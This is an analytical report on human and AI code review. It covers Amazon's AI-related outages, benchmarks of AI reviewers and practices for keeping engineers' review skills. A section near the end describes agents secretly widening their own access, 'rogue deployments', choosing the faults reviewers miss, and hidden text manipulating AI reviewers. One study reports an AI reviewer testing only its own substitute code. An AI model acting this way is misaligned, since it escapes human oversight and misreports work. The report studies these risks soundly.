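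Amazon called the cause "user error", meaning a misconfigured role that gave an engineer more access than intended. The company told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

These accounts are compatible, since Kiro could have made the change and the engineer's excessive permissions could have let it reach customers. Neither account suggests that a reviewer examined the change and missed the fault. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which implies that it had not always been required. The failure lay in permissions and the absence of a review, so it is not evidence about whether reviewers had lost skill.

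The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's previous coding assistant. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", though The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Too little information is public to say what failed. A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, and none of these reports links it to a coding agent.

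Amazon's retail website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Roytburg, including one lasting about six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting.

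Amazon says the incidents were unrelated and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) quotes another statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that Amazon's systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

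Much of the dispute depends on the difference between AI-written code and AI-assisted changes. An engineer who types a faulty change on an agent's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon's denial therefore doesn't contradict the first version of the briefing note. Last Week in AWS, a site that comments on Amazon's cloud business, mocked the company for relying on this distinction.

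By Amazon's account, the wiki incident was partly a failure of understanding. Someone who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date. The engineer may once have known this, may never have learned it, or may have been too rushed to check. The damage also spread because the company's safeguards did not contain it. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty "software code deployment", which doesn't explain why nobody caught the fault.

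### The disputed sign-off rule

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's retail systems, wrote in a briefing note that senior engineers would have to approve their junior and mid-level colleagues' AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The plan may have changed after Treadwell wrote the note, or the company may not consider the requirement new.

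The evidence that Amazon tightened its procedures in some way is stronger. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important retail systems. The same report links one of the outages to Amazon Q.

A sign-off rule makes sense if inexperienced engineers can't judge an agent's work. It would do nothing about excessive permissions, and it would use up senior engineers' time. Suppose a senior engineer has four junior colleagues who each produce ten AI-assisted changes a week. Reviewing each change for fifteen minutes would take her ten hours a week. If she has only four hours, she can spend six minutes on each, and her approval may be little more than a formality. Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026, according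 to Roytburg, though the first round fell mostly on middle managers. The public accounts don't show whether the teams behind the outages were short of reviewers.

### Whether AI-assisted changes fail more often

A list of outages has no comparison group. Software companies had outages before coding agents existed, and once AI helps with most changes it will have helped with most of the faulty ones too. If *p* is the share of all changes that are AI-assisted and *a* is their share of the changes that cause incidents, then an AI-assisted change is

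(*a* / *p*) / ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*))

times as likely to cause an incident as any other change.

The press reported four retail incidents, and Amazon said one of them involved an AI tool, so *a* is 25%. If AI assisted half of the retail business's changes, an AI-assisted change was a third as likely to cause an incident as one made without AI, but if AI assisted only a tenth, it was three times as likely. None of the accounts gives the actual share, and four incidents are too few to support a conclusion anyway. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Amazon could test this by comparing the failure rates of similar changes made with and without AI.

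Even a higher failure rate wouldn't show that engineers had become worse reviewers, since agents might simply introduce more faults.

The cause is clearer in an open-source case, although it involved security reports rather than an outage. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, used to pay people who found security faults in its code. It ended the payments in January 2026 after AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time without identifying any real faults, as Baltes and colleagues recount from the project's mailing list. The maintainers could still recognise worthless reports, but they had to read each one to do so.

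## Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

The curl maintainers would have lost little time if software could have reliably sorted real security reports from worthless ones. Similarly, if AI systems review code better than people do, a company loses little when its engineers get worse at reviewing it.

### The case for ending compulsory human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes. His argument has three main premises.

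He first argues that agents can serve the purposes of review at lower cost than a colleague. They can find defects, enforce a consistent style, explain a change to anyone who asks, and update the documentation when the code merges. He adds that human reviewers are easy to match, citing a 2015 Microsoft paper's conclusion that they rarely find deep errors in logic.

His next premise is that human review of agents' code provides no real assurance. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error. The reviewer approves them because the tests pass and a proper check would take too much effort.

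Finally, human reviewers can't keep pace with the code agents produce. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the queue grows as agents write more. As AI reviewers improve, fewer defects remain that only a person can find. Monperrus thinks the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes. He would have a separate agent review the code and call in a person if its confidence is low or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

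The premise about pace has the best support. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the share of pull requests that got a substantive review fell by almost half. The premise about assurance is weaker because the 2015 paper he cites for it predates coding agents. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people still found 67% of the faults planted in small programs they had never seen. Human reading can provide assurance if people have time to do it.

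Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones therefore depends mostly on how well agents review. Much of Monperrus's evidence concerns how well they repair reported problems. That is a different task, because the agent is told that a fault exists, while a reviewer has to determine whether there is one.

### Bugs that agents catch and miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The researchers collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of these changes; for the rest, the researchers traced a bug that had got past review from its later fix back to the pull request that introduced it. They added 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company.

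Each agent received a copy of the project as it stood at the time. It had restricted internet access and no hint that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity and received credit if the known bug was among the first five. Three language models judged whether a finding matched the bug, and their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 40.

The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source projects, including 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%. These results are strong evidence for Monperrus's view, especially the share of bugs found that human reviewers had missed.

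The results show how much the agent and human reviewers overlap, but not that the agent is better, because the researchers chose the bugs so that human reviewers had caught exactly half. The agent alone would miss 28.1% of these bugs, people alone 50%, and the two together 17.9%. A team that uses both would therefore miss over 50% more bugs if it dropped human review, and nearly three times as many if it dropped the agent.

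Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it took knowledge of the rest of the project or a test run. Changes meant to fix a bug were harder to review than new features, perhaps because agents checked mainly whether the fix worked and missed what else it broke.

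Results were also up to 25.5% lower on the private codebases, the kind most engineers under a mandate work on. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that private code also requires specialised knowledge that was missing from the models' training data.

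The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and about 8% running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do.

The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate because every change contained a known bug and nobody judged the agents' other findings. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, so the other five or so could have been real problems or false alarms that would waste the author's time.

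Scores also vary widely between tests. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) used 584 changes with known defects. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, found 8.1%.

### Wrong approvals and false alarms

Two studies from November 2026 used both correct and faulty code, which let the researchers measure wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude models 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. At its default effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. At high effort, it accepted 25 of the wrong changes.

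The researchers counted about one in six such Django changes as wrong. At that rate, out of 1,000 changes, Opus 5.5 would reject 88 of the 167 wrong ones and 48 correct ones. The share of correct changes would rise from 83% before review to 91% among those it accepts, but about a third of its rejections would be mistakes.

The AI reviewers may have missed fewer errors than reported. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some apparent misses may have been sound decisions. Zax Shen, the lead author, also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers, and so had no obvious incentive to show that they miss so much.

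Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got much worse results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. The two Amazon researchers had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of agent-written code. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
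|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Some models approved nearly everything, while others rejected about half of the work they reviewed, whether or not it was correct. Opus 5.5 was best at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work, but it correctly judged both members of a pair only 19% of the time.

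Suppose a firm used these reviewers on 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. At these rates, Opus 5.5 would stop 23 faulty changes and reject about 70 sound ones, while GPT-6 Astra would stop 60 and reject about 526. Sorting through GPT-6 Astra's nearly 600 rejections would use up much of the time the firm had hoped to save.

These were unusually hard cases. The agent that wrote the code had already tested it and submitted it as finished, so the obvious mistakes were gone. The reviewers also had to give a single verdict, while Yang and colleagues' agents could list several suspicions and got credit if one was right. Error rates in everyday review are probably lower, but a reviewer still has to catch the mistakes an agent misses in its own work.

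A weak reviewer can still be useful if it examines every change. In the worked example based on the company that doubled its output, automated reviewers had to stop about 18% of the faulty changes they examined to make up for reduced human coverage. Opus 5.5 stopped 23% even on these hard cases, though most of the other lenient models stopped fewer than 10%. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

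False alarms cause problems even if no person reads them. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers passed comments from GitHub Copilot's code review to two Claude models tasked with repairing violations of a project's rules. The comments made no clear difference to how many violations the models repaired. On pull requests with nothing to repair, the models still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

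An AI reviewer can also reject code without testing it. In an experiment reported in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty small programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that version.

### What happens when people read the AI's review first

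Many firms will keep a human reviewer and give her the AI's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement with 29 developers. They asked each to review three small programs containing planted problems: one unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a list of every planted problem, which they presented as AI-written. Not everyone completed all three, so the study collected 72 reviews.

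Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. With its help they found more minor problems than they did unaided, but they did not find more of the serious ones. They saved no time, even when given a complete list of the problems, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better reviewer would point out more of the serious faults, but its reviews may still narrow where people look. Developers who started from a review, including the complete one, mostly looked at the lines it mentioned, whereas those working unaided commented on many different parts of the code. Yang and colleagues' figure of 17.9% for people and agents together depends on the people having searched independently. If they look mainly where the agent has already looked, they will add much less.

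In 2023, Google randomly gave about half its developers an AI tool that commented on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that here too, reviews took as long as before.

People can still help by filtering out AI reviewers' false reports. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study of models trained to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the model reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

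### Errors that author and reviewer share

Monperrus's answer to missed defects is to run several independent agents and require them all to agree. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 19.5%. If they always miss the same faults, they miss 30%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

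Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviews miss largely the same bugs. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. If misses were independent, three such reviews would together miss about 4%. But when an agent combined three reviews by the same model, the resulting list still missed 32%. Combining reviews from three different models did no better, and both approaches cost more than three times as much as one review. Some of the shortfall may come from the combining step, which can drop a correct finding or rank it below the top five.

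The problem is worse when a model reviews its own work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code. The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code, so they seem more lenient towards code like theirs in general.

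Adding a review by a different company's model may help catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by that Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

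### Requirements nobody wrote down

Human and AI reviewers can only compare code with what they know about its purpose. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that without a separate statement of what the software should do, an AI reviewer checks the code against itself.

Zietsman tested AI reviewers on small sets of planted bugs. Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as an off-by-one mistake, in every run. Bugs that broke rules from specialised fields were harder to catch. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and four AI reviewers all missed the error in five attempts each. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time.

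These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis. In an early version, comments in the code happened to state the rules, which gave the reviewer something to compare the code with. Zietsman removed the comments to test what the AI knew by itself. Firms can do the opposite and write their rules down, ideally as tests that fail when the code breaks a rule.

An agent reviewing the cancellation feature could find the nightly program that ships cancelled orders, because that program is in the codebase, and may find it sooner than a new engineer would. The agent can't discover that the warehouse manager promised a customer never to unpack a sealed box unless somebody has recorded the promise, but an engineer who has worked with the warehouse might know about it.

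### Responsibility and judging the reviewers

Monperrus accepts that a named person must approve changes to regulated software, because the law expects a human decision-maker. Kamalı and colleagues would keep people in charge more widely, making the main decisions while reviewers supervise specialised agents from the creation of a pull request to a retrospective on the review. Under either plan, the person who signs must be able to recognise when to refuse, or her signature will give the company someone to blame without making the software safer.

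Someone also has to measure how reliable the AI reviewers are. Yang and colleagues' benchmark relies on bugs that people had noticed, half of which came from human reviewers' comments. If people stop reviewing, firms will lose that source of test cases. They can still plant faults or learn from incidents, but they need engineers who can tell a realistic fault from an artificial one.

Even experts have trouble deciding what counts as correct. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their code changes after the reviews and altered 11 labels, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. AI models proposed many of these corrections, but the researchers checked them and made the final decisions. If the same kind of model wrote the code, reviewed it and graded the review, an error repeated at all three steps could go unnoticed.

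### When the agent itself may be the risk

The faults discussed so far have been accidental. Some people also want human review to protect against an agent that violates its instructions, for example by secretly giving itself more access than its task requires. AI companies have particular reason to worry about this, because their agents write much of the code for the next generation of models.

Independent evaluators take this possibility seriously enough to study it. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic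 harm from Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

Average catch rates are a poor guide to the risk that an agent will do harm on purpose. If faults are accidental, a reviewer who catches 72% of them on average removes most of the problem. But an agent that meant to do harm could choose the kind of change its reviewers were worst at checking, so the risk depends on their catch rate in the hardest cases. A low rate of ordinary bugs isn't reassuring either, because a capable agent might write excellent code until it had a reason to write harmful code.

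An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code might share whatever led that agent to misbehave. Monperrus acknowledges that text hidden in a change can manipulate an AI reviewer, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. A person isn't vulnerable to such instructions in the same way, but can still overlook harmful code, and an approval without comment offers almost no protection. Firms also need to limit what agents can access, as Amazon's outage in China showed, even though nobody accused the agent involved of bad intent.

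Engineers' fading skills could become a bigger problem for reviewing agents' work as agents improve. An engineer who can't follow an agent's code can't tell whether an odd-looking step is a clever solution, a mistake or something worse.

### The human skills that would still be needed

If agents did most line-by-line review, it would matter less if engineers got worse at checking style and spotting routine faults visible in the changed lines. They would still need to judge whether code will be easy to maintain. In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers were considerably better than agents at catching maintainability problems, though worse at catching severe bugs.

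Engineers would also have to decide what the software should do and specify it precisely enough for agents to check the software against it. The specification would have to cover awkward cases, such as when a customer cancels an order that the warehouse has already packed.

If AI reviewers replaced human ones, engineers would still need to recognise when a finished product behaves wrongly, and preferably why. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the ones before. The agents completed 51% of the series unaided, and 59% when they were told after each failed request only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair it. In a further experiment with two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that it was wrong. A person who can diagnose a fault is therefore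 more useful to an agent than one who can only report it, but the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst at debugging.

Engineers also have to settle disputes between agents, such as when an AI reviewer rejects a change but the agent that wrote it reports that the code is correct. The engineer who decides must be able to read that code closely, and must know the system well enough to choose which other changes need a careful human reading. Most respondents to LeadDev's survey said their reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed one.

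Monperrus would have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. These are among the hardest changes to judge, and engineers have usually learned to judge them by first writing and reviewing the routine changes he would hand to agents.

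## Practices that keep reviewers competent

Engineers used to learn by writing the routine changes that agents now write, so a firm that wants competent reviewers has to give them another way to learn. Engineers and researchers have proposed many ways to do this or to protect reviewers' time, but there is little evidence for most of them.

| Practice | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining generated code before using it | Understanding | Tested once, on novices |
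| Agents that teach | Understanding and skill | Prototype without a user study |
| Comprehension audits | Understanding | Proposal |
| Writing some code by hand | Skill and understanding | Advice, with indirect support from short experiments |
| Debugging and incident drills without AI | Skill | Advice, with indirect support from studies of pilots |
| Rotation between building and reviewing | Skill and understanding | Advice |
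| Paired review for juniors | Skill formation | Advice |
| Planted faults | Skill and attention | Tested in airports as a measure, unproven as training |
| Smaller pull requests | Time | Advice that developers endorse |
| Load limits | Time | Advice |
| Targets for review depth | Attention | Advice, with support from a correlation |
| Fixed rules for skipping human review | Time | Advice, with small tests of AI reviewers |

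### Explaining code before using it

The most direct remedy for weak understanding is to make people explain AI-written code before they can use it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 undergraduates and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a web-development tool. Each had 90 minutes to build a React application that lets students choose courses and warns them when two clash.

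Sankaranarayanan randomly divided the participants into three groups of 26. One group wrote the code by hand, with React's documentation but no AI. Another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model, but a plugin blocked each large piece of generated code until the participant had typed an explanation of how it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants needed a 3 to pass, which meant explaining cause and effect. Those who only described what the code did scored 1 or 2 and received guiding questions. Participants took 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected answers only repeated the request or the names in the code.

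Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and planted a fault in each participant's own program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the student reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
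| Average score on 12 automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Sankaranarayanan reports failure rates of 77% with unrestricted AI and 39% with required explanations. With groups this small, the true difference could be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The group without AI had the lowest failure rate, 31%, but the difference between it and the group that had to explain was only two people. The group without AI had met just 42% of the application's requirements when time ran out, so its members were probably repairing smaller programs.

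The explanations took a median of 14.2 minutes per person, or roughly two minutes each. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer opened about 44 pull requests a month, so writing one explanation per pull request would take about an hour and a half a month. Professional changes are often larger than the pieces of code in the experiment, so explaining them would take longer.

The experiment probably overstates the method's benefit. The plugin asked participants how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program keeps, and the planted fault was in that part of the code. One sample of a passing answer included the detail that the code waits for the database to confirm. The questions may therefore have partly prepared participants for the repair task, and the benefit might have been smaller if the fault had been in the code that detects clashes.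 The group that had to explain the code also spent 16 minutes longer building. No group spent that extra time just reading, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of slowing down.

The result may not carry over to professionals. As Sankaranarayanan acknowledges, an experienced engineer may already understand the code, so the explanation only delays her. She may also recognise this kind of fault in code she has never seen, and she would normally have AI to help with the repair. An engineer with an output target could easily get around the requirement by having another assistant write the explanation. That would be harder if she had to explain the change aloud to the colleague reviewing it, who would also learn from it.

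*Agents That Teach*, by Mehra, Suri and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture (2026), describes a less intrusive approach, a prototype called SHIELD that never blocks the work. The coding agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other agents compare the ideas in the change with a record of what the developer seems to know, which they can initially build from code she wrote herself. If they detect a gap, they queue a question for her to answer whenever she likes. If her answer is weak, she gets a short lesson and, later, another question to check whether she has learned it.

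An engineer who is behind on her output target can leave that queue unanswered for months. The lessons also depend on the coding agent's explanation of its own reasons, so if that explanation is wrong about how refunds work, she could learn the same mistake.

### Examining a team's understanding

A firm can also test understanding after the work is done. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The research could be a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and it might include many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for it, even if agents did nearly all of it.

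The auditors study the work in advance, then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. For every important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to explain the design, what the code does and how it fails, and why the team made its decisions. Contributors must know the results well, but don't have to explain a trained model's inner workings beyond what the industry generally understands. They must have had this understanding when they approved the work.

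The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause development of the work and any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the shortcomings the auditors found. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and a fail must not count against anyone in a performance review.

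If auditors choose work at random and a share *f* of it would fail, their chance of finding at least one failure in *n* audits is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one piece of work in four would fail an audit, it takes nine audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure, and 45 if one in twenty would fail.

Audits take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit, not counting the weeks auditors need to learn how the company works. An ordinary software firm could have an engineer from a neighbouring team do the audit, since that engineer already knows much of how the company works. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI research but consider such uses worth researching. Nobody has yet tried out the audits' grading standards.

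Even doing well in an audit shows only that someone can explain the work, not that she would notice a fault in the next change. The main benefit may come from people knowing they could be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### Practice at writing and debugging

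Reserving time to write code by hand is the simplest way to protect general programming skill. No AI Fridays, a campaign by the chief executive of the web-development project htmx, asks teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week. It allows AI review tools because engineers can learn from comments on code they wrote themselves. A full day takes up a fifth of the working week, though the team still gets the code it writes that day.

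Copeland (2026), an experienced developer, writes in *Why Even Write Code in a Professional Context?* that he can no longer find a convincing professional reason to write code by hand, a conclusion he says he hates. He argues that if AI-written code falls short of a team's standards, the team can put those standards in its instructions to the AI and have an automated check reject code that breaks them.

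Writing code produces code, but it is also practice that keeps someone able to tell whether the standards are right and whether the check covers the case that matters. Copeland's argument is strong if only the first purpose counts. It is still unclear how much practice people need to keep this ability. The experiments with beginners show that people learn more when they do the work themselves, but not that two hours a week will preserve a veteran's skill.

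What engineers write by hand probably matters as much as how long they spend on it. They learn more about how the system works from a moderately difficult change in their own codebase than from small, safe jobs, which teach them little about it.

A less time-consuming habit is to think before prompting. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, advises people new to the industry to form a hypothesis before they prompt, read the changes, predict what might fail and sometimes work through a problem by hand. Writing down a prediction takes a minute or two, and the tests then show whether it was right. People will drop this habit first when they are in a hurry, because nobody else can see whether they kept it.

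Debugging needs its own practice, since agents now do much of it. A team can reuse the second half of Sankaranarayanan's experiment as a drill, in which engineers are told only the symptom of a fault planted in a copy of the system and have half an hour to work on it without AI. In an incident drill, several engineers work on a simulated outage the same way, using logs and alerts. Pilots who had rehearsed familiar instrument failures did no better on unfamiliar ones, so a team should change the fault each time. The team could also give engineers an agent's confident but wrong diagnosis, which is closer to what they will face in a real outage.

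Under a rotation, engineers alternate between building in one part of the codebase and reviewing changes to it. Some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for long-haul pilots, who would also fly short routes. Work is slower for the first weeks after each switch, and the rotation doesn't help keep an engineer competent as a reviewer if she hands everything to an agent during her building weeks.

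Paired review is for junior engineers who have not yet learned to review code. The junior reviews a change alone and writes down her concerns, a senior engineer does the same, and then they compare notes. The junior should go first and without seeing the AI reviewer's comments, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly looked at the code an existing review had flagged. If each review takes half an hour and the two talk for fifteen minutes, one change takes an hour and a half of engineers' time instead of half an hour. A rushed senior may just give the answer, which removes most of the junior's practice.

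Developers are more interested in using AI to build their skills than in limiting its role in mentoring. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) turned the views of 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines for using AI at work. A year later, the researchers asked 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer which guidelines they wanted to adopt. Limiting AI's role in mentoring had the least support, at 61% of those who had an opinion, compared with 88% for using AI as a coach for building skills.

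### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Planted faults can both train and test reviewers, as they do in airport screening. An engineer takes a real change and adds a kind of fault the team has met before, such as a refund that runs twice. The change goes to a reviewer as usual. After the reviewer approves or rejects it, the system reveals the fault and blocks the merge in either case. The block has to be automatic, because a planted fault that reached customers would discredit the exercise.

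Some of the faults should be omissions, such as cancellation code that never notifies the warehouse, because those are the hardest to see in the changed lines. The team also needs to count false alarms on changes without a known fault, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

Planting faults for reviewers to catch does not work if they learn to recognise planted faults instead of real ones. It also fails if managers use the results to rank individuals, because a few dozen faults a year are too few for a fair score and engineers would start warning one another about them.

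### Keeping the work within reviewers' reach

Practice doesn't much help a reviewer who has only six minutes per change. The most popular remedy is smaller pull requests. Of the developers with an opinion in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 94% wanted AI to make changes in increments that a person can review and to hold consequential ones for human approval. However, splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and reviewers may miss a fault in how two pieces work together if each looks fine by itself. Where managers count pull requests, engineers can also raise their numbers by splitting changes.

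A load limit ties the number of changes to the time available. If an engineer has *H* hours a week for review and a careful review takes *m* minutes, her limit is

60 × *H* / *m*.

A reviewer who has six hours a week for reviews and spends 30 minutes on each can review 12 changes a week. If agents send her 20, her queue grows by eight a week, and after ten weeks 80 changes are waiting. A limit prevents engineers and their agents from opening more changes than the reviewers can handle. It is meant to slow output, but managers who have promised to double output are likely to make exceptions. Engineers may also combine several changes into one to stay under the limit, so it has to cover the size of changes as well as their number.

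A firm could track review depth alongside output by setting a minimum share of pull requests that must get a substantive review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects by Shane McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But teams that review more may also be more careful in other ways. A reviewer can also meet the target by typing "nice work", so the firm would need a second engineer to check a sample of the reviews.

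The remaining option is to let some changes skip human review under rules the team writes in advance. The engineer who made a change shouldn't decide whether it skips review, because a deadline gives her an incentive to judge it low-risk. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey wanted human approval steps "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)", meaning software that stops the merge rather than an instruction the agent might not follow. In the same survey, 84% of those with an opinion wanted to bar AI from making final decisions about security- or performance-critical code.

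In Zietsman's small experiments, AI reviewers did worse on bugs that broke specialised rules. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In each of five reviews, the AI raised a point about sorting, missed the error and declared the code correct. These results suggest that a change is also a better candidate for skipping human review if the team has written the relevant rules as tests.

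In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 37% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach. Developers who use AI this way may be unable to check the result, so someone who knows the area should check it.

A team can test its rules for which changes skip review by having people closely review a random sample of those changes. Suppose 5% of them are faulty. Reviewers who catch every fault would need to examine 45 changes to have a 90% chance of finding a faulty one, while reviewers who catch only 60% of faults would need to examine 76. Finding no faults in a sample is therefore weaker evidence that the rules work when the reviewers have lost skill.

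### A plan for a team of ten

The numbers in the plan below are invented for illustration. Ten engineers each work 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, and each hour costs the firm $100. Together they work 18,400 hours a year, at a cost of $1.84 million. Each engineer reviews about 500 changes a year, or 11 a week, and the weekly limit is 12.

| Activity | Team hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
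| Writing code by hand, two hours a week each | 920 | $92,000 |
| A 90-minute debugging drill each month, with four hours' preparation | 228 | $22,800 |
| A fault-finding test twice a year, including preparation and marking | 215 | $21,500 |
| One planted fault per engineer per month in ordinary review | 90 | $9,000 |
| Total | 1,453 | $145,300 |

That is about 8% of the team's time. The hand-written code is still useful, so if engineers produce half as much by hand as they would with an agent, the net cost falls to $99,300, or 5.4% of the budget.

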